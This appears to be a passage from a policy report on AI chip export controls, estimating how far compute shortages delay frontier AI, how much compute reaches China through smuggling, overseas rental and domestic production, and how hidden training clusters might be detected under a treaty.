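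Perfect enforcement would answer only part of Chatham House's case against relying on export controls. It would stop smuggling, but Chinese developers could still make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, which Chatham House considers the more important problem in the long run. Huang's argument would also hold without smuggling, because the controls would still fail in the long run if China learned to make equally good chips. Even controls that succeed reduce sales and make allies resentful. A hardware overhang could also follow a pause that everyone obeyed, so that objection is about whether the delay would make people any safer.

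Whether restricting chips is worth the remaining drawbacks depends on how dangerous AI is and how soon. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to the plan was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to slow it down. Alexander replies that, in the plan's forecast, governments do not seriously consider it until 2028 or 2029, when its supporters think the danger will be hard to miss.

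## How much a shortage of chips slows frontier AI

People who agree that superintelligence may come soon can still disagree about how much a shortage of chips would delay it. A developer can improve its models by using more chips or by finding methods that need fewer, and a restriction on chips acts directly only on the number of chips. Effective compute combines the two:

growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

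Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given AI capability needs. Epoch AI found that American developers increase their training compute fivefold each year. If their new methods also need only a third as much compute each year for the same result, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Growth in efficiency is much harder to measure than growth in compute, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year.

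### How fast methods improve

The low end comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that uses a model's size, amount of training data and date to predict how well it guesses the next piece of text. They attributed any improvement that size and data could not explain to better methods. They estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months (plausibly 5 to 14), so efficiency grows nearly threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later stages such as training it to reason step by step.

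Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure from newer models. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much a model gains from more compute and *b* rises as methods improve. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. It averaged 0.168, and *b* rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But *k* differed a lot between the three families, so the plausible range runs from no growth at all to 50-fold.

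The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a given score on an index of benchmarks, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that score and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for single scores ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, because each depends on a handful of models. A reader commenting on the post objected that newer models may owe some of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks, but still expected the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's 2025 models to fall about 13-fold in a year. The post's final guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

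MIRI's figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce a result with less compute. They don't directly measure how fast the best models would improve on a fixed number of chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that three estimates of about threefold a year measure different things, so their agreement is no reason to trust them.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys these studies. Its author, who also worked on the threefold and sixfold estimates, guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Sixfold or tenfold seems a reasonable middle value, but a conclusion that would fail at threefold is not reliable.

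### If the world's compute stopped growing

Suppose, as an illustration, that a worldwide cap froze the compute available for training. Before the freeze, effective compute grew 15-fold a year (fivefold from chips and threefold from methods). Afterward it would grow only threefold. The time *t* that developers would need to make a year's worth of their former progress satisfies 3^*t* = 15, so

*t* = ln 15 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

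If efficiency grows sixfold per year, effective compute would have grown 30-fold per year before the freeze. After the freeze, efficiency gains alone would take ln 30 / ln 6, or about 1.9 years, to match one year of that growth. The table gives the same calculation for the other estimates of efficiency growth. Its last column shows how far a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail without a freeze.

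| Growth in efficiency per year | Source | Time for a year of former progress under a freeze | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.9 years | 8 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 7 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.6 years | 6 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.4 years | 5 months |

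A three-year freeze on compute would delay the frontier by about 1.8 years if efficiency grew threefold a year, and by about 10 months if it grew 60-fold. A cap that let compute double every year would slow progress less. With efficiency growing threefold a year, progress that used to take a year would take about 1.5 years.

The capability scale from the 2025 study gives almost the same answer for the sixfold case. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that they would gain about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, so the same 0.55 units would take about 1.8 years. This estimate comes from the same data as the sixfold figure, so it isn't independent confirmation. The uncertainty is also wide, since the yearly gain at fixed compute could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units, and the same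 progress could therefore take between 1.1 and 5.5 years.

If fabs stopped making AI chips, the leading developers could still expand training for a time by buying or renting chips that others own. A fourfold increase in their compute would sustain fivefold annual growth for about 10 months.

Better methods would also make the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues less effective. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained within the ceiling in a little over four years. At tenfold it would take two years, and at 60-fold just over one. The actual times may be longer, because methods that save a lot of compute in large runs often save much less in small ones. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones if developers applied every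 modern improvement.

### If one country has fewer chips

An export control doesn't reduce the leader's compute, so here the formula gives a rival's lag behind the leader. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, and both increase their effective compute 15-fold a year, the rival reaches each level of effective compute ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months, after the leader.

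A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is less than a year behind, because the leader's effective compute grows tenfold in less than a year. The rival falls further behind only if its supply of chips also grows more slowly. If compute grows threefold a year in China and fivefold in the United States, as Epoch AI found for training runs, and methods become three times as efficient each year in both countries, the lag would lengthen by a little over two months each year.

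### Whether methods improve without more chips

The formula treats chips and methods as separate. If researchers need more and more compute to find better methods or benefit from them, a freeze would slow progress in methods too, and the delays in the table are too short.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with old and new methods. They compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the change of design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

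The transformer saved more compute each year as developers trained larger models, even if nobody improved it. In the statistics, this growing saving looks like a steady stream of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. The smaller changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of normalising data inside the network, each saved less than half the compute. The effects of these changes also overlapped, so combining them with the transformer gave an eightfold saving rather than the 22-fold saving predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

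If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a freeze would stop much of the growth in efficiency, because the savings from methods that developers already use would stop increasing each year. They estimate that someone who had trained with only 10¹⁶ operations throughout would have become about 20 times more efficient through better methods in roughly a decade, a gain of about a third a year. At that rate, the progress formerly made in one year would take nine or ten years instead of 2.5.

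That figure probably understates how much better methods would help. A new design would save more compute in a run frozen at 10²⁶ operations than in one frozen at 10¹⁶. The largest transformers in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the results for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also did not test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the recent progress. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek's V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs look too similar to explain such a gain, but developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often AI-written text. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities had been rising for a year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that a freeze would not stop progress.

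Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing each of 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100s. The draft treaty allows twice that many chips outside monitored sites, which helps explain why it also restricts research.

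Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. But he counts minor and major improvements equally, and Gundlach and colleagues found that very few improvements produced most of the gains. Some ideas are also hard to judge from small experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, and Epoch AI thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. According to Barnett, the compute behind the more demanding improvements has doubled each year. A freeze would still leave developers with millions of chips for experiments, so they could test ideas at today's scale but not at a larger one.

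*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a much closer link between compute and progress. It forecasts the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In its model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve the horizon's growth. Taken literally, the model implies that freezing compute would stop the horizon from growing. The forecast relies on OpenAI's past models and its spending plans up to 2030. Compute and methods improved together over the period of those past models, so the data cannot show what happens when one of them stops improving.

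AI systems might also speed up the search for better methods by doing research themselves. If each doubling of total research effort more than doubled efficiency, progress could feed on itself even with a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI reports that some estimates of this return are above that threshold and others are below it. The Epoch AI author doubts that progress would run away, because training compute would probably become a bottleneck and the AI systems doing the research would also need some of the same scarce chips.

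### Running models and copying them

Developers need chips to run their models as well as to train them, and some of the best recent methods reduce the compute needed for training but increase the compute needed for use. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, teaching models to reason before they answer improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but each answer then took considerably more compute. A developer short of chips could therefore train a good model and still be unable to serve many customers, which benchmark scores would not show.

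Chinese companies have had to choose which chips to use for training and which to use for running models. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei's software was prone to bugs and crashes, which matter more in a long training run on thousands of chips than in running a model. Huawei had publicly described training models on its own chips, but only with several thousand of them.

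Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps developers who are behind. It gives them much better training material than they could easily collect themselves. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied and took only 3% as much compute to train. A follower that can query the leader's model can benefit from some of the compute the leader spent on it without owning the leader's chips.

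However, copying does little for the leader, who has no better model to learn from. MIRI's rates of 16-fold and 60-fold a year therefore apply better to a developer who is catching up than to a frontier that has stopped advancing. Chinese developers can still copy American models when only China is short of chips. But if a worldwide cap stopped the leaders too, everyone would eventually run out of better models to copy, and progress would depend on new methods and data. A given shortage should therefore cause a longer delay when it applies to everyone.

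### DeepSeek and China's shortage

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models. Its example is DeepSeek's V3, which came close to the frontier despite limits on the chips available in China. Within months, DeepSeek also came close to matching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if training methods become several times more efficient each year, especially if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of other models.

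DeepSeek is good evidence that a follower can do a lot with fewer chips. It is weaker evidence about what an effective ban would do, because DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. For most of the first year of controls, Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100, and they bought about 116,000 of them, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

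DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an issue. In its 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek wants more chips, so it has a reason to blame the shortage, but it named a specific weakness, and its explanation is plausible because models learn more facts by training on more text.

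ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. About 900,000 of these came from chips made in China. About a million more were in data centres abroad that Chinese companies could rent, and the rest were imported lawfully or smuggled. The 90% range is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, mostly because nobody outside the industry knows how much Chinese companies rent or smuggle. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing needs of Chinese models, gave almost the same total.

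On the central estimate, the rest of the world had about six times as much compute as China. If that ratio also held between the leading developers, Chinese models would be about eight months behind according to the formula with threefold efficiency growth, and about six months behind with sixfold growth.

The measured gaps are similar or somewhat shorter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

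### Why the gaps don't isolate the effect of chips

A country's total compute is a weak guide to how much one developer can put into one model. Blablová and Rahman describe a Chinese industry split among dozens of developers, so the best of them may have much less than a sixth of the compute of an American competitor. In that case the formula predicts a longer lag than the one observed, and copying or better methods would have to account for the difference. Open models are also a poor stand-in for Chinese ones, because some American companies publish their models' weights too. A model may also be further behind on tasks other than cyber ones.

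Differences in method between companies can be as large as the measured gap. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, and performed about as well. Both companies are American, and export controls limited neither. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a fivefold difference equals about seven months of growth.

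Developers that train towards well-known benchmarks can look closer to the frontier than they are, and so can any follower if the leader keeps its best models private for a few months. The gap between Chinese developers and the frontier also reflects a partial shortage of chips. Over a third of their estimated compute is in foreign data centres and some of the rest comes from smuggled chips, so they would probably trail by more if the controls had worked better.

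Measuring the effect of the controls also requires knowing how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. They already trailed in 2022, and the growth of their training compute had slowed before the first controls. The controls account for about three months of a six-month gap if Chinese developers would have trailed by three months anyway, and for all six if they would have caught up by now.

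## How controls are evaded and how much gets through

Chinese developers are less short of chips than American officials intended, because there are three ways around the controls. Smugglers take chips to China illegally, data centres abroad rent out chips that never enter China, and Chinese companies make their own. ChinaTalk breaks down its estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents as follows:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Legal status |
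|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought openly | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Lawful when sold |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Illegal to send, legal to buy in China |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Lawful in China |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Generally lawful until November 2026 |

The figures for open purchases and Chinese-made chips come mostly from company reports. ChinaTalk simulated the figures for smuggling and cloud computing, because smugglers and cloud companies don't publish theirs. A reader of the article pointed to one possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk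 counts inside China, but only about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit operations.

### Counting smuggled chips

Sending a restricted chip to China breaks American law, but buying and selling it inside China is legal. Dealers there advertise openly, so reporters can count them and ask about their stock. The Financial Times found that Chinese dealers sold at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. The controls had raised the price of a rack to about $489,000, roughly 50% more than similar equipment in the United States, but the chips were still easy to find.

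The most thorough count of smuggled chips is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the paper estimates both the number of chips leaving lawful channels and the number on sale in China. The two estimates should roughly agree if both methods work.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and news investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of this total.

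Epoch AI then adjusted the total for three kinds of uncertainty. Some reports may be false or exaggerated, so it assumed that they were about 80% accurate. Some chips may never have reached China, so it counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. Finally, it assumed that investigators and reporters had discovered only about 25% of all smuggling, with a 90% range from 10% to 80% (a note to the study gives the upper end as 60%).

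The estimate depends heavily on that detection rate, as a rough calculation with the middle values shows. Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,000 and the smaller cases 28,000. 80% of their sum is about 150,000. Dividing that by a detection rate of 25% gives about 600,000. A rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000.

Epoch AI estimated this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and 90% of the results fell between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

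Nobody knows the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It thinks chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace the earlier shipments. These comparisons are reasonable, but no data on chips directly supports the figure.

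For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, which is consistent with the Wall Street Journal's count of more than 70 and the New York Times's count of nearly 100. Fewer reporters looked in 2025, so it used a wider range of 20 to 200. It put each dealer's yearly sales at about 200 to 12,000 chips, and higher for the months when the United States had banned the H20. Epoch AI guessed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and raised the total to include the rest. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

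Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments state specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute, not counting what it rents abroad, and about 3% of the world's. If the top of the range is right, most of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 had been smuggled.

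The combined range is narrower than either of the original ranges because averaging cancels out independent errors. But some of the errors may be related, since both estimates draw on the same news reports and the same researchers chose the assumptions for both. The true uncertainty is therefore probably a little wider than the published range.

### How the estimates compare

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier given a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, but CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

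ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as one H100 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table compares the medians in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's yearly medians don't add up exactly to its total because medians of uncertain quantities usually don't sum to the median of the total.

| Year | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
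| Both | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Much of the difference between the 2025 estimates comes from the kind of chip. The raw chip counts are closer, at 216,000 and 280,000. But Epoch AI thinks about half of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and one Blackwell B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s.

The agreement between the three groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's way of counting dealers. One new case can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors announced the Super Micro case.

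Even so, Washington has licensed more compute for China than smugglers probably delivered. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reports that the roughly 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers include H200s and a comparable AMD chip. They would therefore provide more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling, though they may not all be delivered.

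### The main cases

Prosecutors have proved very little of this in court. The largest case is the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. Prosecutors say that Yih-Shyan Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, and two others had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China (WTOP News, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Epoch AI infers from other passages of the indictment that most of the servers went there. Liaw pleaded not guilty (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*), and one defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. They did not charge Super Micro, which said that the alleged conduct violated its policies.

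The evidence against Megaspeed is that many of the chips it imported are unaccounted for. According to news reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, about 50,000, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, but they are not necessarily in China.

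The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the two departments announced no charges in their joint statement of November 2026. Singapore questioned Megaspeed's chief executive but could not find enough evidence to charge her. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

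Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in the month of the visit. But a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight more months, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission. If the report is right, identifying Megaspeed as a suspect did little to stop the shipments.

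Nvidia had long denied that anyone was smuggling its chips to China. In December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to House members that smuggling had occurred, according to several lawmakers quoted in The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). He did not say that Megaspeed was involved.

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Texas, led to a conviction on a much smaller scale. The Justice Department announced it on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). The company Hao Global made a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. This is the only entry on Epoch AI's list for which Epoch cites a plea deal, and it makes up 0.6% of the alleged total.

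Other cases are still allegations. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people over several hundred Nvidia chips allegedly sent to China through a company called Janford Realtor, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and employees of Super Micro, with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers. The case involves 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). That would be about 1,000 chips if each server held the usual eight.

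On 1 October 2026, American agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of selling servers worth that amount to the Chinese government. The indictment mentions 27 servers with H100s that cost about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips. Some of the chips were older A100s, so the total in H100-equivalents may be lower.

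Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but his company is not on the list that Epoch AI published in April 2026. This supports Epoch AI's view that a good deal of smuggling was not yet known. But the known allegations cover only 282,000 H100-equivalents, and reaching the median estimate of 660,000 would take more than 40 additional cases of this size, or a few more as large as Super Micro's.

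The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency responsible for catching smugglers, is small. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases had probably made about $140 million in profit, more than double the $55 million that the bureau spent on enforcement in a year. By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six investigations.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling one into China. American export rules mainly controlled where chips went and who received them. A rented chip stays where it is, and the customer sends it instructions and data over the internet and gets back results. Renting to a Chinese company was therefore generally lawful unless the company was on a sanctions list or wanted the chips for a forbidden purpose, such as some military work. The November 2026 rule narrowed this gap.

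Renting is probably the largest of the three routes and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk's median estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents includes a cluster that the American company Oracle built for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

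Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. This figure covers all types of data centres, so Chinese companies' share of the AI chips there could be higher or lower. A Malaysian data centre called A201 should open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers for a large Chinese technology company, according to *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, a Hindustan Times summary of New York Times reporting.

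ChinaTalk gives no separate figure for Singapore, and sales records are a poor guide to how much compute the country has. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says Megaspeed routed the chips it bought to other countries and they never entered Singapore. In another case, Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

The companies that own the chips can also be hard to classify. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies owned by Chinese firms had leased or sold advanced chips to others in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

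ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre. This seems wrong for a single large cluster, because the chips exchange data with one another inside the building during training, and a short delay in reaching the operator in China hardly matters. A reader of the article made a similar point and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* quotes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas.

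Rented chips are a less secure asset than the same number of owned chips, because a renter can lose access when a licence runs out or the chips' owner cancels the contract. Smuggled chips keep working in China whatever the US government decides.

### Making chips in China

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Chinese buyers had acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, which together equal about 700,000 H100s in computing power. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came next with 470,000 chips, but they equal only about 70,000 H100s. These conversions rely on manufacturers' claimed speeds, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether the chips reach them.

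If Huawei kept shipping at its late-2025 rate, it would deliver about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or roughly 690,000 Ascend 910Cs. That would be slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled in 2025. Huawei's actual output in 2026 depends on how many processors and how much memory it can get.

SMIC, which makes the processors, has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest patterns with older machines that must expose the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the fab finishes fewer wafers and more of the chips on them are faulty. At the 20% yield that Anthropic gave for the Ascend 910B, SMIC would discard four chips for every one it could sell. Raising the yield to 40% would double its output of working chips without new machines, so counting SMIC's machines is not enough to predict how many chips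 Huawei will get.

TSMC, rather than SMIC, may have made some of Huawei's past chips. CNAS lists TSMC as a second maker of Ascend chips and notes that the US government was investigating TSMC's role. TSMC had alerted American officials to a possible violation in October 2024, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. If the figure for Chinese-made compute includes Huawei chips that TSMC made, it overstates what China can make alone.

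Memory is the other limit. Huawei could buy high-bandwidth memory from South Korea until the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and any stockpile would have delayed the shortage. The obvious Chinese replacement is CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary computer memory, but its share of the high-bandwidth market must have been tiny in mid-2026, because three firms outside China still supplied practically all of it.

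High-bandwidth memory is difficult to make because the manufacturer has to connect the stacked chips through tiny vertical holes, and a single bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had, for example, a 95% chance of working, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work (0.95⁸), but only 54% of twelve-layer ones. CXMT is expanding quickly and aims for 30% of the general memory market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware, but a company that succeeds with ordinary memory may still have trouble making stacks that work.

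Huawei's output is limited by whichever is scarcer, processors or memory. If SMIC made enough processors for a million chips but Huawei had memory for only half a million, better yields at SMIC would not increase output. American controls on memory can therefore limit Huawei even if SMIC improves faster than expected.

### Catching a state that breaks a treaty

Smuggling is also the best available evidence on how well people could hide chips from a worldwide treaty, and it suggests that enforcement is slow. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants about ten months after the shipments they describe in most detail, and Lui about two years after his. The authorities knew of some suspects before the public did, since the Commerce Department had blocked shipments to Super Micro's customer long before the indictment.

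A treaty would need faster enforcement, because a hidden cluster could finish a dangerous training run within weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a cluster must be to escape detection. The table lists its findings alongside the time a cluster would need to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations at half its top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
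|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 32 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into stopping misuse of chips that are already monitored, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect finding undeclared chips to fail first as better methods let smaller clusters train dangerous models. Inspectors can switch off a data centre they know about, and governments can halt production at the few fabs that make advanced chips, but neither measure stops the use of existing chips in a data centre that inspectors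 haven't found.

Satellite imagery works well for finding large data centres. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it also needs cooling equipment normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. This was a single test with very few small sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

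Electricity records are less conclusive. A data centre draws nearly constant power, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. A 0.1-megawatt cluster would be hidden among millions of ordinary business customers. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government breaking the treaty could block.

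All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that searchers could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Supply records set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

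*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) proposes concentrating on tracking chips and their supply chain instead of looking for secret data centres. A state could evade a search for large data centres by spreading one training run over many small ones, but it would still need the chips. Inspectors would count the declared chips in person and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes any.

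Whistleblowers can reveal what cameras and satellites miss. A secret programme needs engineers, builders and technicians, any of whom might talk, though a smaller site has fewer of them. CNAS wants the United States to pay people who report chip smuggling, as it already pays those who report securities fraud. The securities programme has helped the government collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. But a government that broke a treaty could frighten its workers into silence far more effectively than a smuggling company could.

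Using several detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding a site would together have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³). But a state that put its cluster underground, generated its own electricity and kept its staff on site would weaken all three, so the real chance would be lower.

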